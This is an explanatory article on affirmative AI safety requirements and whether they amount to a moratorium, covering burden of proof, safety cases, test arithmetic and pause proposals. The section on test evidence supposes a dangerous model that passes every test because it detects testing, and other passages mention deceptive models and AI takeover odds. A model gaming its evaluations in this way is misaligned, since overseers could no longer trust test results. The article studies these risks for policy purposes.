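# Affirmative AI safety requirements as a de facto moratorium

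## What an affirmative safety requirement is and why it is called a moratorium

An affirmative safety requirement is a rule that forbids an activity until the developer has shown that its risk is below a set level. Drug companies in the United States work under such a rule. They run trials and report the risks, and they cannot sell a drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed the same kind of rule for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Critics reply that no developer can currently show that such a model is safe, so the rule would in effect be a moratorium, or a suspension of the work. Some supporters agree that it would have this effect and want the rule for that reason.

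In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for AI. In their scheme, a regulator defines categories of risk and sets an acceptable level for each, and a developer must show that its development and deployment practices keep the risk below that level. Their sample figures are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These figures are only illustrations, and they are incomplete because they don't specify a time period. A nuclear regulator, by comparison, asks that damage to a reactor core occur less than once in 10,000 years.

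The paper also cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10 to 25%. That is at least 10,000 times higher than 1 in 100,000. The comparison is rough because Amodei was talking about the technology as a whole and not about one company's model, but it gives some idea of how far the risk would have to fall.

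A developer could offer regulators evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training process, along with evidence about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Under this approach, the absence of clear signs of danger is not enough to show that a model is safe. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that little of the stronger evidence existed in 2024. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen the case for a model's safety, and formal guarantees for frontier models were rare.

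California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is a disclosure law. According to AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The act sets no limit on a model's risk and doesn't require an official to approve a model before its release. An affirmative safety requirement is instead a form of approval regulation, in which nobody may make or sell a product until a regulator has approved it based on the evidence.

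### Who must prove what, and how well

Black's Law Dictionary, quoted in NY Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, defines the burden of proof in part as the rule that decides which side loses if neither has any evidence, or if the answer is "simply too difficult to find". Most of the dispute over AI is about that last case. When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the developer may proceed if the burden is on the government or on outside auditors, but not if it is on the developer.

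The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. People easily run it together with the level of acceptable risk. The risk level is the number a developer has to stay under; the standard is how sure the regulator has to be that the developer does. "Reasonable assurance" and "high assurance" are standards, and so is the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt". Wasil and colleagues put numbers on the risk and none on the sureness, which leaves open how hard their requirement would be to satisfy. (At what point a burden becomes impossible to meet is partly a matter of calculation.)

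The developer makes its argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that they have become prominent in the safety policies of leading AI companies. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four groups and illustrates them with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or a person who does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the judgment of another, credible AI system.

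They expected developers to rely first on inability arguments and to lose them as models improved, since a model that could do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. They then rated sixteen arguments by how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. They gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment, which is 100 times higher than the 1 in 100,000 in *Affirmative safety*, although Joshua Clymer and David Krueger co-wrote both papers. Both figures were examples, but the gap suggests how unsettled the numbers were.

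### Training, release and the compute threshold

A safety requirement can apply before or during a model's training, or only when the finished model is about to be released to outside users. Whether a proposal can fairly be called a moratorium depends heavily on which kind of requirement it contains, because a company barred from releasing a model may still be free to build one and use it in-house.

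For that reason many safety researchers regard a rule on release alone as too weak. METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that such a rule does not cover misuse by a company's own staff, harm done by a misaligned model inside the company, or theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the legislature had to write separate duties to cover purely internal use. *Affirmative safety* covers both development and deployment. Clymer and colleagues wrote about deployment, including internal deployment, and said others could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training.

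This adaptation is difficult because, before training starts, there is no model for a red team (testers who play the attacker) to probe or for anyone to inspect internally. The developer would have to argue from earlier and smaller models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and the design of the training process and its security. A regulator could make this easier by checking at intervals during training. But for the same risk level and standard of proof, a rule on training requires the developer to make its case when it has the least evidence.

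Rules of either sort must specify which models they cover, and legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set reporting duties at 10^26. The order is no longer in force, but SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold (DLA Piper, 2025).

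That figure soon became outdated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that the company clarified that its count includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. An affirmative safety requirement that began at 10^26 would therefore not have applied to most of those models, however strict its standard of proof. California's Department of Technology must reassess the definition every year, beginning by January 2027.

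### Four kinds of halt

A ban forbids an activity outright and has no set end date. In the early 2000s, several member states of the European Communities kept national bans on biotech products, such as genetically modified crops, that the Communities had already approved for sale.

A moratorium is a declared suspension, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The best-known request for one in AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the letter did not call for a pause on all AI research or on systems already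 on the market.

A conditional pause takes effect only when a stated event occurs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer whose models reached a limit would not go past it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone, according to the proposal as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

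A de facto moratorium is a halt that results from a rule or practice without anyone declaring it. The European biotech dispute is also an example. The European Communities had a working approval procedure on paper and, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US Trade Representative's record of the case, flatly denied that any moratorium existed. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel found that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003. According to the legal database InforMEA, the panel called it de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. Five member states, the European Commission, or both had prevented approvals by what they did or failed to do.

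An affirmative safety requirement does not fit neatly under any of these headings. The legislature sets a rule but does not declare a halt. Each model is assessed separately, so one developer with a good case could go ahead while its competitors waited, which a moratorium would not allow. The exit condition, meaning the finding that ends the halt, is sufficient evidence of safety, and it is part of the rule from the start. If no developer has such evidence, however, they all have to wait, and the requirement becomes in practice a moratorium with no end date. Some later proposals explicitly prohibit frontier training by default. The 2023 letter had already linked the two ideas by calling for experts to use the pause to write safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

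### The exchange of April 2023

A month after the letter, Akash Wasil, later first author on *Affirmative safety*, argued in a LessWrong post, *Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023), that the burden should shift to companies, which would produce evidence of safety for a government or government-approved body to review. He was arguing with people in his own field, because some of those who test models for dangerous capabilities seemed to assume that a model was safe if they found nothing wrong with it.

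He gave several reasons. Permanent loss of human control would be far worse than getting safe AI a few years or decades late. Tests might never become good enough to catch every danger, particularly in a model with an incentive to hide it. Developers would have more money, expertise and access than any auditor. He pointed to the FDA as a model and did not claim that the US government was more likely than not to set up anything like it.

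One commenter first replied, "If you think that AI development should be banned, you should say that." Wasil asked where the post had proposed a ban. He said that requiring developers to show beyond a reasonable doubt that their models are safe seemed "quite different" from banning AI development, but added that he might be missing something or expressing himself badly.

The commenter argued that nobody knew what a proof of safety for an AI model would look like, so the most obvious reading of the proposal was that all AI development stops. On this view, demanding proof makes sense when people already know that some designs are safe and want developers to show that they are using one. The policy would therefore be a full ban if enforced as written, and might have little to do with safety if enforced loosely. As examples of loose enforcement, the commenter imagined a six-thousand-page "proof"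 filed with a government bureau, which would in effect reserve AI development for large companies with compliance departments, or a requirement to prove something narrow, such as that a model will never output a racial slur.

Wasil and the commenter disagreed less about the facts than it seems. In a footnote to the post, Wasil had already written that a few groups were studying what evidence would establish safety beyond a reasonable doubt, and that he did not think there were concrete answers yet. He suggested full or nearly full understanding of a model's decision-making as one possible criterion. He wrote that companies should develop the tests and that, until they could, "we should err on the side of caution," but he did not say there whether caution meant stopping. He and the commenter differed over what a burden of proof is for. The commenter saw it as a way to sort known safe designs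 from unsafe ones, which is useless before anyone can tell them apart, while Wasil saw it as a default for the period when nobody can.

The commenter's conclusion was also broader than the post supported. In another footnote, Wasil limited the post to tests of existing models and excluded checks before training, though he thought a full regime would probably need them. On a narrow reading, the proposal would have blocked releases but let training continue, at least as long as companies could pay for it without selling the results.

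Two other readers endorsed the same principle but had very different tests in mind. One preferred the term "burden of evidence" and expected that in practice a company would report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model without finding problems, which companies could do within months. Another, commenting on a copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with Wasil and went much further. This reader thought a superintelligent system's alignment would have to be perfect, with no failure modes at all, a test that perhaps no company could ever pass.

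### The questions that the dispute mixes

The thread ran together four questions, and later arguments about affirmative safety have often done the same.

1. Can any developer meet the requirement? This is mostly a technical matter, and the answer changes with the risk level, the standard of proof and the state of the science.
2. If no developer can, does frontier training stop? That depends on whether the rule covers training or only release, where its compute threshold lies, and whether regulators hold out for the evidence or settle for paperwork.
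3. Would a halt be good? Wasil's comparison of a delay with a permanent catastrophe bears on this and does nothing to show that the requirement can be met.
4. Should people who want a halt ask for one openly? The commenter's opening line was about candour, and it would keep its force even if a halt were an excellent idea.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. The commenter thought that nobody could meet the requirement, expected training to stop only under strict enforcement, and gave no opinion on whether a halt would be desirable. Someone else might expect the evidence to arrive within a few years and support the requirement without wanting a moratorium. The demand to "say that" doesn't apply to that person, only to a supporter who expects that no developer will ever produce the evidence and who presents the rule as an ordinary safety standard.

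## When a burden of proof stops the activity it covers

A regulator who must approve or refuse a frontier model is weighing a benefit against the chance of a catastrophe. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss if it happens and B the benefit if it does not. Approval brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected loss of pL, and refusal brings neither. Approval is the better choice only when the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss, which works out to

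p < B/(B + L).

If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the limit is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If it is 19 times the benefit, the limit is 5%. These numbers and those in the example below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

The limit depends heavily on what is counted in B and L. If refusal only postpones a model, B is the value of having it sooner, which is smaller than the value of having it at all, so the limit gets stricter. Refusal removes the risk only if nobody else trains a similar model. A regulator who treats human extinction as an infinite loss gets a limit of zero, which no amount of evidence can meet. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) warned against such decision rules in *An FDA for AI?*, because a testing exercise can always produce an imagined end of the world, and this alone should not trigger the most restrictive response. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues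 (2026) object more broadly in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that cost-benefit analysis handles high uncertainty and unquantifiable harms poorly. The formula still shows what a burden of proof demands once a legislature has picked a limit, by whatever method.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the regulator starts at p = 10%. The odds that the model is dangerous are then 1 to 9, and they must fall to about 1 to 1,000 to meet the 0.1% limit, which is a reduction by a factor of about 111. By Bayes' theorem, this requires evidence that a safe model is about 111 times more likely to produce than a dangerous one.

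If 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones pass a test, a safe model is about 3.2 times (95/30) as likely to pass as a dangerous one. A pass would then lower p from 10% to about 3.4%, which would satisfy a 5% limit but is still about 34 times a 0.1% limit.

The developer can run more tests. If the tests err independently, their factors multiply, so four passes give a factor of about 101, just short of what is needed, and five give about 318, which is more than enough. But a safe model has only a 77% chance of passing all five, so the regulator would reject almost a quarter of safe models.

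But if a dangerous model that passes one test passes them all, for example because it can tell when someone is testing it, 30% of dangerous models get through any number of tests, and p stays at about 3.4% at best.

| Limit on p | Factor needed, starting from 10% | Passes needed if tests err independently | Passes needed if a dangerous model that passes one test passes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
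| 1% | 11 | 3 | no number is enough |
| 0.1% | 111 | 5 | no number is enough |
| 0.001% | 11,111 | 9 | no number is enough |

If the tests are independent, meeting a limit a hundred times stricter takes only four more passes, but if their blind spots are fully shared, even a 1% limit can't be met. So whether the tests all miss the same dangerous models probably matters more to the charge of a hidden ban than how strict the limit is. Even partly shared blind spots can make a strict limit impossible to meet. If only 5% of dangerous models would pass every test, the factor can never exceed 20, and p never falls below about 0.55%. Meeting the 0.1% limit requires that share to be under 1%. More tests of the same sort won't help a developer in this position, which needs another kind of evidence, such as an understanding of the model's internal workings.

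The starting estimate also matters. A regulator who starts at 1% gets to about 0.3% after one pass, and one who starts below 0.1% needs no evidence. A statute that sets a limit but does not specify who supplies the starting estimate therefore leaves much of the burden undefined.

A high standard of proof also makes approval harder when the risk is uncertain. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may yield only a very broad range. Suppose assessors can say only that the probability of catastrophe, p, is between 0.01% and 10%. A regulator who wants high assurance has to judge by the top of that range and refuse approval, even if the middle looks acceptable. Raman and colleagues recommend wide margins of safety and an affirmative safety approach, but they also ask for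 thresholds that are "good, not perfect". These recommendations conflict when the range is this wide.

### The limits that people have proposed

Other industries have worked with numerical limits for decades. Ziosi and colleagues report that under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the engineer Chauncey Starr formalized the first risk analyses for nuclear power even while the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union.

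Many industries set an upper and a lower limit on risk and apply the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") between them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that an operator in this middle zone may go ahead once any further safety measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. A rule with a middle zone is less likely to halt an industry, because an operator there can comply by taking all reasonably practicable safety measures, without proving that the risk is negligible.

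For AI, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggested that the government cap each company's existential risk at 1% per month. Several third-party assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk, and the regulator would use a weighted average. The group, which forecasts AI progress, arrived at the figure through a worked example. It supposed that going at full speed from fully automated coding to AI better than the top human experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposed that regulation could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, that comes to roughly 1% each per month. (Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together run about 42%.)

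The group called this threshold "enormously high" compared with the one for aircraft, but thought even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve during such rapid change. It based the number on what it thought the United States could achieve without losing its lead. The number would be hard to justify with the approval formula, which at 1% allows approval only if the potential loss is no more than 99 times the benefit. A limit chosen for its feasibility is less likely to work as a ban, but on the group's own figures, choosing it that way means accepting a 40% chance of takeover.

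*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a looser example for a smaller harm, a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are abilities at which a model needs more safeguards. These thresholds give little indication of how likely harm is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate and that a fixed number tempts companies to produce low estimates. It concludes that risk thresholds should, for now, inform decisions without determining them, which means that exceeding one would not by itself stop a training run.

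How long a risk ceiling would delay development depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modeled a ceiling close to 1% a month and a promise that no milestone would arrive more than 12 months late. In his scenario, without new safety knowledge, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. A company that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows up to 30 months for development, so both the ceiling and the deadline look feasible. If safety research were half as productive, the work would take more than 34 months and the regulator would have to break one of them. Gan took his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and nobody has measured how productive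 safety research is, so the regulator would have to set the ceiling before knowing whether it meant a modest delay or one of several years.

### Four conditions for a de facto moratorium

A strict limit does not stop training on its own. Under an affirmative safety requirement, a training run can still go ahead if the developer produces the evidence, if the rule does not apply to that developer, if the developer breaks the rule and gets away with it, or if the regulator settles for something weaker. A de facto moratorium closes off all of these routes, so it has four conditions:

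1. No developer can obtain evidence of the required strength.
2. The rule covers everyone who could train a frontier model.
3. The government enforces it.
4. The regulator accepts no substitute for the evidence.

The halt lasts only as long as all four hold.

A safety requirement may not cover all AI development. A rule on release doesn't restrict training, and a compute threshold misses models that developers train efficiently enough to stay below it. A national rule doesn't apply in other countries. The AI Futures Project estimated that if the United States halted AI development, China would take about a year to catch up, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. On that estimate, an American requirement could hold back the world's frontier for about a year, after which China would advance it.

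A restriction that binds only one company has even less effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each gain from finishing first and each bear only part of the danger they create. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%. That rule nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of their computing power. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but not as much. The 18 months and the 75% are again the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

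Enforcement depends on whether the government can see what it regulates. Carpenter and Ezell thought companies selling computing power could probably detect the largest training runs, because these need so many chips in one place. Detection would get harder if training became cheap enough for many small laboratories, or if developers moved to countries with laxer rules. Even the FDA, which has far more experience, struggles to hold companies to their promises. Drug makers owed 85 follow-up studies on medicines approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26 of them.

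A regulator under pressure might accept an audit or a spending commitment in place of proof. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model of the race, the accord does not slow anyone down, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Requiring the model's three companies to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%. If regulators accepted such substitutes, the requirement would not be a moratorium, but it would also give little of the protection its supporters wanted.

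### What happens when the regulator does not answer

A rule also needs a default for cases where the regulator has not decided. If silence counts as refusal, an understaffed agency may delay even a developer with excellent evidence, and a backlog can cause a halt unrelated to safety. If silence counts as permission, the developer no longer has to prove safety once the deadline passes. In the worked example, a model that nobody had time to test would be released with p still at 10%.

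OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, evaluate the most capable models before public release. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline for lack of people or hardware, the developer could deploy without penalty. Even if CAISI met the deadline, it could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to deploy.

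In a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, like the blueprint, Khan (2026) observes that this gate constrains developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. She adds that two of its main subjects, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, have no agreed method of measurement. Those evaluations would take the longest, so the deadline would tend to favor the developer where the evidence was weakest.

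Anthropic (2026) proposed a stronger agency that same month in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Here too, developers could deploy a model unless the agency acted. The agency could prohibit further deployments after certain violations, such as a missing risk report or an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. One optional safeguard against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own risk assessment.

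Neither proposal is a full affirmative safety requirement, and neither could cause a de facto moratorium on training, since both apply at deployment. To keep the burden on the developer, a statute would have to require that an application be rejected if the evidence falls short or the agency runs out of time. It would then need to fund the agency well enough that it rarely ran out of time.

### How far the drug model carries over

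Carpenter and Ezell asked whether FDA-style regulation could work for frontier AI. In their view, approval regulation is distinctive because it combines mandatory testing with a regulator's veto. Because the regulator can refuse approval, companies test more than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods more closely.

Drug companies can meet this burden largely because they can repeat their tests. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients will have it. Doctors also know which reactions to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them well. An AI developer cannot repeat a catastrophe thousands of times as a test, and a thousand harmless conversations with one model are not a thousand independent trials of whether it would do serious harm if it had the chance.

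Carpenter and Ezell found several other ways in which drug approval fits AI poorly. A drug is a particular molecule, but people can alter an AI model after approval by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when the altered model becomes a new product that needs a new approval. Some of AI's risks have no known probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. They compare this problem with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

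Timing is another difficulty, because an AI model can be dangerous before its release, whereas a failed drug on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone. A regulator might therefore have to approve large training runs, or even the operation of large data centers. Carpenter and Ezell considered the greatest obstacles to be enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

They said explicitly that their analysis was not an "impossibility result" for approval regulation. The FDA's powers developed slowly. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market but gave it no veto over new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came only in 1962, after advances in statistics and clinical trials. Regulators might use lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, to learn how to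 define a model and what to measure.

Drug regulators also accept surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. A cancer drug may win approval because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. For AI, a surrogate might be a measurable property of a model that reliably accompanies safe behavior. Using one would relax the condition that the regulator accepts no substitute, and a good surrogate could turn a requirement that now looks impossible into an ordinary one. If the surrogate were bad, however, developers would meet the standard without making the public any safer. Medical researchers still argue over surrogates in drug approval, even though they can later check them against deaths.

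*Certified Safe* (2024) supported approval regulation for frontier models more firmly than Carpenter and Ezell's paper, which it cites. It nevertheless made seven preparatory recommendations, calling three urgent and saying that governments should seriously pursue the other four before applying such a regime. That order avoids an accidental moratorium, but frontier training continues without the requirement in the meantime. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledged a weakness in any such gradual approach, noting that drug law advanced partly through crises, while the worst AI risks might leave conditions that are hard to recover from.

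## Proposals whose authors expect a halt

Several of the strictest proposals for AI were written by people who say openly that training would stop. Others would prohibit only systems that nobody has built yet, or set conditions that a developer might or might not be able to meet. The wording of these documents is good evidence of what their authors want and of who loses when there is too little evidence of safety, but weak evidence of what the proposals would do. No government has adopted any of them, and an author who expects a halt is making a forecast that could be wrong.

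### A cap with a burden of proof beneath it

In October 2023, six months after his exchange on LessWrong, Akash Wasil published *Taking control* with Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI (Miotti and Wasil, 2023). They wrote it for the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain was about to host, and proposed two compute thresholds. A global moratorium would apply above 10^24 operations, which they described as about the size of ChatGPT, with an exception only for an international research body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). They also proposed a somewhat lower "danger threshold", but gave no number for it. Between the two, a company could train a model only after convincing a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.

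The affirmative safety requirement in this scheme therefore applies to models below the frontier, while a declared moratorium stops work on frontier models. In April, Wasil had called such a requirement "quite different" from a ban, and by October he was proposing both, for models of different sizes.

Development between the thresholds might halt as well. Miotti and Wasil suggested that a company might have to show how its model reaches conclusions, every fact the model knows, and that breaking through its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. At a minimum, they wanted compelling evidence that the model would not deceive people of its own accord. They then wrote that "in practice, AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety", called this concerning, and said that companies might have to explore new approaches. They did not say that companies would have to stop in the meantime,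 but companies would have to if the regulator insisted on evidence this strong. It might not insist, because the criteria were only illustrations and the paper also suggested borrowing probabilistic risk assessment from the nuclear industry.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has a plan with a similar structure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models it describes as near-frontier, used four to five times the permitted amount. A developer could not exceed the cap by presenting a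 safety case. Inspectors would also check that training runs below the cap used only approved methods, because a new method would be a sign of forbidden research.

The agreement restricts research because a cap on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without any monitoring. The coalition would also have to locate existing chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, end the United States' lead, hurt industry and financial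 markets, and make some kinds of authoritarian abuse possible. They think racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, is worse.

### What would end MIRI's halt

Two members of the same MIRI team had explained their aim a year earlier in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). They called a worldwide halt "our desired strategy" and expected that it might last decades, though one passage allows for centuries. The halt could end once humanity had "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. They wrote that the field lacked even a theoretical roadmap for solving the technical problems with confidence.

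Their immediate request was more modest. They saw too little political will for a halt, so they wanted governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. A government could support this without believing it was time to stop.

The later draft agreement lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. They include an alignment field that has been solving its problems for several years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These are mostly tests for the whole field, so a company with excellent evidence about its own model would still have to wait. Safety cases have a smaller role in the 2025 agenda, as one way to identify low-risk systems that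 people could keep using during the halt.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *New report: An International Agreement* complained that MIRI had no good exit plan. The commenter also wanted developers to scale up only with credible safety cases, but thought that control-based cases, which are meant to hold even if a model has bad goals, would be enough. The commenter's main objection was that the agreement would substantially slow practical safety research. This is a serious problem for any halt that ends only when research succeeds, because research restrictions could delay the evidence needed to lift them. Scher and colleagues hoped to keep these restrictions narrow but accepted that they might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Barnett and Scher mostly deferred the question of what to do during a long moratorium.

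### Prohibitions on superintelligence

The text of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) demands much less. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. It sets no compute threshold and does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed.

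The threshold for the prohibition is also unclear. The introduction to the statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin), the institute's press release, defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" of them. A developer might reach the "most" threshold well before the "essentially all" threshold, and might not know before a training run whether the resulting system would reach either.

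This vagueness matters because someone would have to turn the statement into rules. Scher and colleagues presented their agreement as an example of how the prohibition could work in practice, and their cap is below what companies were already using in 2025. This would turn a prohibition on a system that does not exist yet into a halt to training runs that companies already know how to do. The institute described its demand differently. Its press release contrasts "slowing down AI development" with the signatories' goal of controllable tools for problems in health, energy and education.

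The signatories interpreted the sentence in different ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, treated safe design as a scientific problem to solve on the way to superintelligence. But the actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, the scientific condition could never be met. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban it". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used the word "moratorium", and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used "ban".

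The statement does call for a moratorium in the ordinary sense, though only on superintelligence. Russell's description fits the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support. The prohibition would stay if the public refused a design, even if every scientist agreed that it was safe.

The same demand reappears as one of 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A coalition agreed on the declaration at a meeting in New Orleans in January, and Hardin's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026) reports that it was released on March 4. The wording of the demand has changed slightly. It now requires a scientific consensus that developing superintelligence "can be done" safely, instead of that it "will be". This is easier to satisfy, since scientists could agree that a safe method existed while doubting that a particular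 company would use it.

Another principle in the declaration is closer to an affirmative safety requirement. It calls for "pre-development review" of highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", by overseers with the authority to prohibit them. Such a review could cover a frontier model that nobody would call superintelligent. The declaration does not specify how much risk is acceptable, how strong the evidence must be, or what happens if the reviewers cannot decide, so it is unclear from the text whether training would stop.

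The declaration's website lists the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the campaign group PauseAI among its endorsers, along with the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, many of which concern children, jobs and privacy. The teachers' union's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that its leaders want frontier training to stop. Because the three AI groups also endorsed the declaration, the various proposals are not entirely independent calls for the same thing.

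### Rules that a model could pass

The remaining proposals would judge models one at a time, and they differ greatly in what they would require of a model. PauseAI sets the highest standard. The February 2025 version of its proposal would allow companies to train the most powerful general models only "if their safety can be guaranteed" (PauseAI, 2025). The rule applies to any general model that has more than 10^12 parameters, is trained with more than 10^25 operations, or is expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. An international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve both training runs and deployments.

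Taken literally, a guarantee is a risk limit of zero, which no developer can meet. PauseAI has considered the possibility that nobody ever meets its standard. The earlier version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) called for a "pause", and the newer one calls for a "temporary pause", but both say that if the alignment problem turns out to be unsolvable, "we should never allow training of such systems."

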